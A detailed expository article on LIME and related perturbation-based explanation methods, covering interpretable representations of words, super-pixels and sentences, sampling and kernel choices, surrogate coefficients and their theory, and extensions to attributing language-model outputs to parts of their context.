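# Words and super-pixels as features in explanations, and the limit K on their number

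## Explaining a prediction by switching parts of the input on and off

A classifier takes an input, such as a film review or a photograph, and returns a probability for each of several classes, such as positive and negative, or wolf and husky. The most accurate classifiers are often neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why the network produced a particular output. One family of explanation methods removes some parts of the input, runs the classifier on what is left and records how the output changes. After enough trials with different parts missing, the method assigns each part a number that represents its contribution to the prediction. For text, the parts are usually words. For images, they are super-pixels, which are connected patches of pixels similar in colour and position.

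The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a support vector machine and on a neural network. Each explanation shows at most K parts of the input, often 5 or 10, out of what may be a hundred. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

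### What the model computes on and what a person can read

People can seldom make use of the quantities that a classifier computes on. A text classifier may first turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers whose individual meanings no one can state. An image classifier works on three colour values per pixel, so even a small image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Saying that one of those numbers raised the probability of "wolf" by 0.00002 might be true, but it would not help anyone understand the prediction.

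Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use two separate descriptions of the same input. The first consists of whatever features the model uses. The second, the interpretable representation, is a vector in {0,1}^d that marks each of d units that a person can recognise, such as words or super-pixels, as present (1) or absent (0). The original input's vector is all ones. Every other vector represents a perturbed sample, a copy of the input with one or more units missing.

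A bachelor thesis in mathematics has about the smallest example possible. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, takes a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels and cuts it into four quarters, numbered 1 and 2 along the top and 3 and 4 along the bottom. The 65,536 pixel values shrink to four switches. The vector (1,1,1,1) is the picture itself, and (0,1,1,0) is the picture with its top left and bottom right quarters painted black. (Real super-pixels follow the contours of the image instead of a grid.)

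The choice of units also determines what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can convey the rule, and more samples or a better fit would not change that.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the picture is divided into four quarters, and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 whenever quarters 2 and 3 are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. LIME has no access to this rule and uses only the classifier's outputs.

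Once the units are fixed, LIME draws 0/1 vectors at random. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version, which keeps or removes each super-pixel independently, with equal probability. The text version draws its vectors a little differently. Four units allow only 16 vectors, so one could try them all. One of Garreau and Mardaoui's pictures has 72 super-pixels, which allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ vectors, so sampling is unavoidable. The LIME documentation gives defaults of 1,000 samples for an image and 5,000 for a text.

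The random draw happens among the 0/1 vectors because random changes to raw pixels would mostly produce noise, and random changes to a string of characters would produce gibberish. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), whose *bLIMEy* splits LIME into separate modules, call sampling in the raw data meaningless for images and text. They add that sampling among the units keeps the samples close to the original input, since each is that input with pieces removed.

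LIME then turns every vector back into a real text or image, because the classifier accepts only those, and runs the classifier on it. When there are several classes, LIME explains one at a time, so it records a single number for each input, usually the probability of that class. Converting the vectors and running the classifier takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Google's Inception network took around 10 minutes per image.

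A function called the proximity kernel then weights each sample by how close it is to the original. The weight is high when few units are missing and falls almost to zero when nearly all are. For the four-quarter picture, the software's default kernel for images gives a weight of 1 to the intact picture, 0.87 to a copy missing one quarter, 0.50 to a copy missing two, and 0.14 to a copy missing three.

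Finally LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that takes the 0/1 vector as its input and tries to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The usual surrogate is linear:

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

Here z is the 0/1 vector and w_j is the coefficient of unit j. A user reads w_j as how much the presence of unit j adds to the output. For the cat picture, a weighted least-squares fit over all 16 vectors gives quarters 2 and 3 a coefficient of 0.55 each and the other two 0.01 each. This is a fair summary, except that the surrogate splits the credit between quarters 2 and 3 because a sum of separate contributions cannot express that the classifier needs both together.

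The user sees a display of the coefficients. For text, this is typically a bar chart of the largest ones, with the words coloured in the document by the class they count towards. For images, it is the picture with the top positive super-pixels highlighted, usually five according to Garreau and Mardaoui.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation. The explanation of the prediction at x is

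$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

In this formula, x is the input and f is the black-box model, reduced to its output for one class. G is the family of surrogates LIME can choose from, for instance all linear models, and g is one of them. The kernel π_x weights each sample by its closeness to x. L(f, g, π_x) measures how unfaithful g is to f, and it grows as g departs from f on the heavily weighted samples. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, which could be the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model. LIME uses a strict version of the coefficient count to enforce the limit K.

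For linear surrogates the unfaithfulness is a weighted sum of squared errors. Write h_x(z) for the text or image that the vector z stands for. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the samples, D is some distance between the sample and the original, and σ is the width of the kernel. With a small σ only samples with very few units missing have any say in the fit. With a large one all samples count about equally.

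The two terms of the objective conflict. A surrogate with more coefficients can follow f more closely, which lowers L, but it takes longer to read, which raises Ω. There is no neutral way to decide how much squared error must fall to justify showing an extra word, so somebody has to choose.

### Why only local fidelity

An explanation that matched the classifier on every possible input would have to be about as complicated as the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a readable explanation should instead have local fidelity, meaning that the surrogate agrees with the model near the input being explained. They illustrate this with a plane divided into two classes by a winding boundary. No straight line can follow the whole boundary, but a straight line can approximate it quite well near any one point. Local fidelity also suits the task of explaining a single prediction, because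 a word that matters across a whole collection of documents may be irrelevant to the prediction for one of them, and vice versa.

LIME counts an input as "near" the original only if it is the original with parts removed. For a review that contains the word "good", LIME tries versions without "good" but never one with "decent" in its place. Local fidelity therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the effect of deletions, not of rewording.

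The width of the kernel, which sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the original input, is also a choice. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, say that there is no principled way to make it and that it can reverse an explanation. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, for the same document and the same classifier; the default is 0.25. The effect is milder for the cat picture, where counting all 16 samples equally lowers the coefficients of quarters 2 and 3 from 0.55 to 0.40. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split a prediction into a sum of contributions, treat the neighbourhood as one of the assumptions that define such a method and want studies to report it.

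Whatever the neighbourhood, one can check how well the surrogate fits in it. The common measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

where f̄ is the weighted mean of the outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect fit on the samples, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant. For the cat picture R² is 0.80 with the default kernel and 0.67 with equal weights, so a tighter neighbourhood buys a better fit. The LIME software returns R² with every explanation, along with the surrogate's prediction for the original input. In the example that prediction is 0.81, where the classifier gives 0.9.

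R² can be misleading because it is relative to how much the outputs vary. If the classifier's probability stays between 0.98 and 0.99 whatever one removes, R² can be close to zero even though the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.01. The root-mean-square error, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses on 50,000 samples within a fixed radius of the input, avoids this problem but doesn't show whether an error is large for the case at hand. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of fault detection in energy systems, reports the mean R² over all test cases. That is reasonable for judging a method, but a person who has to act on one explanation needs the R² of that explanation.

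According to Knab and colleagues, a low value can result from samples that do not represent the neighbourhood well, a surrogate that is too simple, or an unsuitable choice of units. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede this and propose showing users the estimated faithfulness next to the explanation.

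### Getting back from a 0/1 vector to an input

All of this relies on h_x, which maps a vector back to something the classifier can process. The vector alone is not enough to recover the original input. Any whole picture split into four quarters has the vector (1,1,1,1), whether it shows a cat or a bus. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that the original is still recoverable because h_x is specific to the current input and so contains the missing information.

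In practice this means that the program has to store the original. For text, according to Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, it must keep the order of the words and a record of any pre-processing. For an image it must keep the position of every region and its original pixel values. It also needs a fill, the content that goes where a region used to be, such as grey or black. The rest is copying. For a pixel u in super-pixel j,

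$$h_x(z)_u = z_j\,x_u + (1 - z_j)\,b_u$$

where x_u is the pixel's original value and b_u is its value in the fill. If z_j is 1 the pixel stays, and if z_j is 0 the fill replaces it. Text is simpler, since the program can just leave the word out.

Once the division into units and the fill are fixed, the same vector always gives the same text or image. The mapping should also be one-to-one, so that each perturbed sample belongs to exactly one vector. Sokol and colleagues require both properties and find that LIME's representations of text and images have them. For tables, however, LIME replaces a number with the range it falls in, and to get a number back it has to draw one at random from within a range. One vector then gives different inputs on different draws, which makes the explanations less stable than they need to be. With text and images, the randomness is in which vectors LIME draws,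 and a fixed random seed makes that repeatable.

For images, the one-to-one property fails when a region already looks like its fill, because "present" and "absent" then produce the same picture. Van Batenburg assumes this does not happen because most mappings will be one-to-one. That is true of mappings in general, but it is a less safe assumption for photographs with dark corners and a black fill. Switching such a region on or off cannot change the classifier's output, so, as Garreau and Mardaoui note, the region can get a coefficient near zero even if the prediction depends on it.

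Other methods also use this on/off coding, most notably Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee built it on the same weighted linear regression, but set Ω to zero and used a different kernel. With that kernel, the coefficients equal the Shapley values of cooperative game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average effect on the output of adding that unit, taken over all possible orders of adding the units.

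## Words as features: the bag-of-words representation

When the units are words, the interpretable representation is a bag of words, meaning a record of which words are present that ignores their order. (Phrases and sentences can also serve as units, as the next section explains.)

### The local dictionary

Mardaoui and Garreau call the distinct words of a document its local dictionary. The dictionary's size, d, is the number of switches LIME can flip. The sentence "The acting is good but the plot is not good" has ten words but only eight switches, because "is" and "good" both occur twice. "The" and "the" count separately, since the code in the LIME repository treats capitalised and lower-case forms as different words. By default, the code splits a text wherever it finds characters other than letters, digits and underscores, so "don't" becomes two units, "don" and "t". Users can supply their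 own splitting rule.

LIME uses one feature for all occurrences of a word. If it switches off "good" in the sentence above, both copies disappear and the classifier receives "The acting is but the plot is not". The remaining words stay in their original order, so a classifier that uses word order can still do so, although the surrogate ignores it. The coefficient for "good" therefore describes the effect of deleting both copies at once. The first copy praises the acting, while the second follows "not" and counts against the plot. If the classifier handles negation well, the two effects partly cancel, and "good" can get a coefficient near zero even though both copies affect the prediction.

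A LIME explanation has no feature for a word that the document does not contain, so it cannot give that word a weight. LIME makes its samples only by removing words, so an absent word is absent from all of them. If a spam filter lets a message through largely because the message lacks the word "unsubscribe", the explanation cannot list "unsubscribe". If the absence adds a fixed amount to the output, that amount goes into the surrogate's constant term w_0, which the usual bar chart leaves out.

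### One switch per word or one per position

The software controls this with an option named bow, for "bag of words", which is on by default. With the option off, every occurrence gets its own switch, so the example sentence has ten units and the two copies of "good" can have different coefficients. The LIME documentation recommends turning it off only for classifiers that use word order, or when the units are single characters.

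That recommendation dates from a time when many text classifiers just counted words. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use word order, so the default is wrong for them by the documentation's own rule. Among toolkits built on LIME, ferret turns the option off whenever it calls LIME, and DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* has it off by default.

Treating each position as a separate feature gives LIME more coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples. According to the documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, position-dependent explanations can be noisier and need more samples. The bow option also changes how LIME removes a word. LIME deletes the word when bow is on and replaces it with the made-up word UNKWORDZ when bow is off. If the two settings give different explanations of the same text, the cause may therefore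 be the change in features or the change in how words are removed. A later section compares deletion with masking.

### How LIME draws the perturbed texts

The code in the LIME repository keeps the original document as the first of its 5,000 samples. For each of the others, it draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely. Then it picks that many words at random from the local dictionary and removes them from the document.

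The text rule differs from the rule for images, which keeps or removes each super-pixel with equal probability. With 100 super-pixels, the image rule removes between 40 and 60 of them in about 96% of samples and almost never removes just one. The text rule spreads its samples evenly over the possible numbers of removed words. For a document of 100 distinct words, about 50 of the 5,000 samples lack exactly one word, and about 50 have no words left.

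Drawing the number first also makes the switches dependent on each other. In a long text, each word remains in about half the samples, but two particular words remain together in about a third of them, compared with a quarter under independent coin flips. For p particular words, the share is about 1/(p+1). If a classifier reacts only to a combination of five words, about one sample in six would contain all five, compared with one in 32 under coin flips.

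Each sample then gets a weight that depends on its cosine distance from the original. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two 0/1 vectors. If s of the d words are missing, the cosine is √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν is the bandwidth, with a default of 0.25. (The general formula for the kernel given earlier has σ² where this one has 2ν², so a bandwidth of 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.35.) For a four-word review such as "Gripping, funny, never dull", the weights match those of the four-quarter picture.

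| Words removed | Cosine distance | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.02% |

The last column assumes that every number of removals is equally common, as the sampling rule ensures on average.

The weight of a text depends only on the fraction of distinct words removed. A text missing 50 of 100 distinct words gets the same weight, 0.50, as one missing two of four. In a long document, texts missing more than a quarter of their words account for about half of the total weight, so the explanation is only loosely local. A coefficient averages a word's effect over many texts, some missing many words, and may differ from the effect of deleting that word from the original document.

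The code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the default bandwidth appears there as 25, and any value set by hand has to be on the same scale. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose filling the gaps with wording from a language model and compare their method with ordinary LIME. They state that they ran the official software with default parameters and a kernel width of 0.75, which is not the default for text. If 0.75 was used in the text explainer, a sentence missing one of its twenty words would get a weight of about 0.003 instead of 0.995, leaving the regression with almost no usable data. Some of their results look odd. They measure how well each method ranks the words that human annotators marked as important, on a scale where a random order scores 0.5. Their reported improvement of 135% on CoLA, a benchmark of grammatical acceptability, implies that LIME scored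 only about 0.25 there. The kernel width may be the reason, and is worth checking before concluding that word deletion does worse than chance.

### What the coefficients converge to

Because the samples are random, two runs of LIME on the same document give slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if the model's output is bounded, the coefficients approach a fixed vector as the number of samples grows. That vector depends only on the model, the document and LIME's settings.

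Under the theorem, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the ninth power of d and with e^(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth, the exponential alone is e^160, or about 10^69, so the theorem doesn't show that 5,000 samples are enough. The authors acknowledge that the requirement becomes unreasonable for long documents or small bandwidths. In their experiments, however, they ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with the default settings and obtained coefficients close to the predicted ones.

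For a long document and a very wide kernel, which weights all samples about equally, the limit has a readable form. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write it as

$$w_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}]\right)$$

Here 𝔼[f | j present] is the model's average output over the samples that still contain word j. A word gets a high coefficient if the average output is higher when that word remains than when a typical word remains.

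A simple example shows where the factor 3 comes from. Suppose a model returns 1 if the text contains "refund" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over samples that contain "refund" and 2/3 over samples that contain some other word, because "refund" also appears in two thirds of those. The formula therefore gives "refund" a coefficient of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and every other word a coefficient of about 0. Mardaoui and Garreau show that for a one-word model this answer is exact at any bandwidth. This is the result one would hope for, and without it there would be little reason to trust the method on more complicated models.

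If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the coefficients in its explanation are also the sums of theirs. This is because least squares computes each coefficient as a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with weights that depend only on the samples. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of words to get a raw score, then converts that score to a probability between 0 and 1. The sum rule therefore holds for the raw score but not for the probability, which is what LIME normally explains.

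With additivity one can work out explanations for small decision trees. The example that Mardaoui and Garreau use is a model that returns 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With z₁, z₂ and z₃ as the switches for these three words, the model is

$$z_1 + (1-z_1)\,z_2 z_3 = z_1 + z_2 z_3 - z_1 z_2 z_3$$

Each term is a product of switches. With a very wide kernel, the formulas give each word in a product of p switches a coefficient 6/((p+1)(p+2)) higher than that of the remaining words, which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for a pair and 0.3 for a triple. "Food" appears alone and in the subtracted triple, so it gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. "About" and "everything" appear in the pair and the same triple, so they get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each, and all other words get close to 0. For a review of 35 distinct words and the default bandwidth, "food" is about 0.56 above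 the remaining words and the other two are about 0.20 above them, so LIME finds the right three words and ranks the most important one first.

Still, 0.56 is not what happens if someone deletes "food" from a review that contains all three words. The output then stays at 1, because "about" and "everything" are still there. The coefficient is positive because many samples lack one of those two words, and in those samples "food" decides the output. (How much a linear surrogate loses on models that depend on combinations of words is a matter for the section on fidelity.)

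The same arithmetic applies when each word position has its own switch. Suppose "refund" occurs twice and the model outputs 1 if it occurs at all and 0 otherwise. A single switch for the word has a coefficient of 1. With a switch for each position, the model becomes z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, and each copy gets about 0.5 when the kernel is wide. A reader who looks at only one copy would underestimate the word's effect.

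### Linear models on TF-IDF

Many simple text classifiers do not use raw word counts but TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This measure gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the value of word j is

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

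where m_j is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection and N_j is the number of those that contain the word. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word such as "the" that occurs in all of them has v = 1, while "dreadful", if it occurs in nine, has v = 5.6. One "dreadful" then counts for as much as five or six copies of "the". The denominator scales the values so that their squares sum to 1.

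A linear model multiplies each φ_j by a weight λ_j and adds up the results. For such a model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

$$w_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

with φ_j taken from the original document. If the model gives "dreadful" a weight of −2 and its TF-IDF value is 0.3, the coefficient is about −0.82.

The factor exceeds 1 because, when LIME deletes other words, the sum under the square root in the denominator shrinks. This raises the values of the surviving words by about 22% on average, according to Mardaoui and Garreau. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a document in which no single word dominates. Even so, the prediction matched LIME's output at the default bandwidth for a document with 29 distinct words, which surprised the authors.

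The TF-IDF value affects how the words rank, but 1.36 does not, because it is the same for every word. A word can rank first because it has a large weight in the model, or because it is rare in the collection and frequent in this document. The same word can also have very different coefficients in two documents even though the model has not changed.

### What the analysis leaves out

These results are reassuring about simple models, but they hold for a given bandwidth. Convergence means that repeated runs with the same bandwidth agree with each other. Changing the bandwidth can still change the explanation, and can even change the sign of a coefficient, as the example of "came" showed.

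Mardaoui and Garreau also leave out feature selection. They analyse a regression on all d words, whereas a user normally sees at most K of them, with coefficients that LIME has fitted again after dropping the others. Their theorems therefore do not cover the effect of K, and the coefficients shown to the user need not match those in the theory. The two can be expected to differ because LIME's sampling rule tends to keep words together, so a word that remains in the regression picks up part of the effect of the dropped words. With a very wide kernel and a long document, each of the K remaining words takes on a fraction 1/(K+2) of the coefficient of every dropped word. For K = 6 that is an eighth, which can add up if LIME drops several dozen words whose small effects have the same sign.

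### A one-layer transformer

The simple models above do not resemble the ones people most want to explain, so Lopardo and colleagues extend the theory to a small transformer-like classifier. It has a single layer of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word contributes to a weighted average. The layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with different parameters. Each head gives the word at position t an attention weight α_t and a value vector v_t, and a final linear map W turns the result into a score.

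To remove a word, they replace it with a placeholder that stands for an unknown word. Up to a constant factor, LIME's coefficient for the word at position t is then approximately the average over the heads of

$$W\bigl(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha^{\circ}_t v^{\circ}_t\bigr)$$

where α°_t and v°_t are the attention weight and the value vector that the placeholder would have in the same position. The coefficient compares the word's contribution to the score with the placeholder's.

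This is relevant to a long-running dispute about whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that counts for the predicted class from one that counts against it. They also don't reflect what happens after the attention layer. If the final layer W maps a word's value vector to zero, the word has no influence on the score, however much attention it gets. LIME's coefficient reflects both the sign of a word's contribution and the effect of the final layer, and Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind capture more useful information than attention weights alone.

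The coefficient also depends on the placeholder. A word that matters can get a coefficient near zero if the placeholder contributes about as much as the word does, just as a dark region can when the fill is black.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real transformers. The proof requires a long document, a wide kernel and no repeated words, and the model has only one layer, whereas BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, has at least twelve. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors may build up from layer to layer. They also tested the formula on documents with repeated words and report an average distance of 0.808 between predicted and actual coefficient vectors over their test set. That number is hard to judge without knowing how long the vectors typically are. In the review they plot, which has 71 distinct words, the predictions follow LIME's output closely.

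### What a word list can reveal

The best-known example of a word-list explanation uses 20 newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words, none of which relates to religion.

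"Re", "Posting" and "Host" come from the message headers. "Re" marks a reply, while "Posting" and "Host" come from the technical line NNTP-Posting-Host, which LIME splits at the hyphens. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of how the messages were collected. Testing on held-out messages could not expose this, because they had the same quirk. According to a blog post in the LIME repository, "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of the test messages, and only two of these are about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues found that removing the headers does not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then picks up the names of people who posted often.

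The blog post repeats the exercise with a random forest of 500 trees, which reaches 92.4% accuracy, and tests one explanation by deleting words from the message. The forest gives this message a 0.57 probability of atheism, and LIME gives "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class. If the surrogate is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The post reports an actual probability close to this, so deleting two header words was enough to change the predicted class. The developers picked this single message themselves, but the check takes only one run of the classifier and works for any explanation made of words.

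The list itself contained only words and numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues had to recognise that "Posting" was irrelevant to the subject, and then count its occurrences in the training data to find out why the classifier relied on it. The case was also an easy one, since a header word stands out in a debate about religion. (Whether people without training in machine learning notice such words is a question for the crowd-worker studies discussed later.)

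Other lists are harder to interpret. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) applies LIME to a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay from free-text notes. Across 20 discharge summaries, stopwords and other function words, such as "the" and "of", often dominated the explanations. The model may use these words, as the newsgroups classifier used "Re", perhaps because longer or more formal notes go with longer stays. Or deleting a function word may leave a broken sentence unlike those in the training data, and the coefficient may reflect the effect of that break on the model's output. The word list looks the same in both cases. Filtering out stopwords makes it tidier, but a filter that removed every word without obvious meaning could also have removed "Re" from the newsgroups explanation.

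## Tokens, phrases and sentences as units

The on/off procedure works the same way on word fragments, phrases, sentences and whole documents as it does on words, provided the program can remove each unit separately. Larger units make the explanation shorter and require less computation, but the explanation doesn't show which word inside a unit mattered.

### What each unit can show about "not good"

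Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive. Removing "not" raises the probability to 0.9. Removing "good" makes it 0.5, whether "not" is kept or also removed. The other three words have no effect.

With words as units and all combinations weighted equally, a linear surrogate gives "not" a coefficient of −0.4 and "good" a coefficient of 0. The coefficient for "good" is 0 because the word raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is present. Leave-one-out, which deletes one unit at a time from the full text and records the change, gives −0.8 for "not" and −0.4 for "good". These values are correct for this sentence, but a reader who sees "good" listed as evidence for a bad review may well suspect a fault in the classifier.

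Smaller units can make this worse. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser might cut "unlikeable" into "un", "like" and "able", and "like" then gets its own score.

*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) suggests grouping words into n-grams, which are sequences of n words, to recover some of the word order that a bag of words loses. For on/off explanations, however, the groups must not overlap. "Is not" and "not good" share a word, so deleting one also changes the other.

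An explanation can also keep single words as units and give combinations of words their own coefficients. The example classifier is then exactly 0.5 + 0.4 z_good − 0.8 z_good z_not.

| Units | What the explanation displays | What it does not display |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "not" −0.4, "good" 0 | That "not" reverses "good" |
| Phrases | "is not good" −0.4 | That "good" would count in favour on its own |
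| Sentences | The whole sentence −0.4 | That "the plot" has no effect |
| Words and pairs | "good" +0.4, "not" with "good" −0.8 | Nothing here, but longer texts have very many pairs |

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial example, a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words list "never" and "fails" as positive. The scores have some basis, since masking "never" alone changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative, but they make sense only to someone who already knows that the two words work together.

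### Why long prompts call for larger units

A review has perhaps a hundred distinct words, but a prompt to a language model may contain several articles, and each perturbed sample requires running the model again on most of that text. Leave-one-out needs one run for each of the d units, plus one for the full prompt. The full list of scores also has d entries, and few people will read 500 of them.

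*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to whole sentences, and its prompts have about 15 to 24 of them. At 20 words per sentence, the same prompts would have 300 to 480 word positions. For a prompt of d sentences, the method draws 2^d samples or 1,000, whichever is smaller, so the cap applies to any prompt of ten or more sentences.

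Other work tries to compute each score with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists three existing ways to do this for leave-one-out: reusing stored computations between runs, scoring large blocks before small ones, and running a stand-in model that needs less compute. The paper itself studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

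The choice of unit also depends on the purpose of the explanation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Someone checking the answer needs to know which passage to open, so passages are a sensible unit even when computing time is not a constraint. Sentences can also be enough to explain why an AI agent, a language model that takes actions such as calling other software, acted as it did. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), leave-one-out ranked a correct sentence first in 81.25% of cases and among the top five in all of them. However, 81.25% is 13/16, so there may have been as few as 16 cases.

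### Turning generated text into a number

A regression needs a number to predict, but a language model returns text. The usual solution is to measure how probable the original answer remains when part of the prompt is removed. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. If deleting a sentence lowers the first to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.04 and its natural logarithm falls by 2.2.

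*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes the leave-one-out score of unit i as this fall:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

Here Y is the original answer, X is the question, C is the context (the text supplied with the question), and c_i is the unit removed from C. For comparison, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a variant that measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift, not only those of the tokens in the answer.

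Many commercial models return only text, so one has to compare the model's answer to each shortened prompt with its original answer. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) compare several scalarizers, which are functions that turn an output into a number. When they used log-probability to rank input units, removing the top units had a large effect whichever scalarizer they used to measure it, so they recommend log-probability where it is available. Among scalarizers that need only text, BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their tokens, came closest to log-probability.

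Neither measure tests exactly whether the answer changed, because the model may express the same fact in other words after a deletion. The original wording then becomes less probable, and the deleted unit gets credit for a change in phrasing.

### TokenSHAP: scoring every token

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores single tokens, or longer pieces if the user prefers, and needs only the model's text output. It deletes tokens from the prompt, collects the model's responses and compares each with the original response using the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors. A token's score is the mean similarity over prompts that contain it minus the mean over prompts that don't. The prompts always include every version with exactly one token missing, and a sampling ratio determines how many others to add.

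This difference of means is generally not the Shapley value, which weights subsets differently depending on their size. When every subset is included, TokenSHAP's formula weights them all equally, which gives a related quantity called the Banzhaf value. Taken literally, the published pseudocode ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out would, because it sets the number of prompts to the smaller of n, the number of tokens, and the sampled share of all subsets, and so never adds random subsets to the n single deletions. "Smaller" is presumably a mistake for "larger".

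To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the original words. The mean difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so their mean difference should be about zero. It was about half of TokenSHAP's, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that TokenSHAP "significantly excelled".

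### ContextCite: a short list of sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to generated text, with sentences as units. It keeps or deletes each sentence of the context with equal probability and computes the probability p of the original response. It then fits a linear surrogate to the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a linear function fitted to p itself could predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the user selects one statement in the response, p is the probability of that statement given the response up to that point.

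ContextCite has no proximity kernel, so it weights all samples equally. A typical sample lacks half the context, so the surrogate describes how the model's output changes under large deletions as much as under small ones. This gives up the local fidelity that LIME is designed to provide. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this choice by their results, in which linear surrogates were often accurate over the whole range of deletions.

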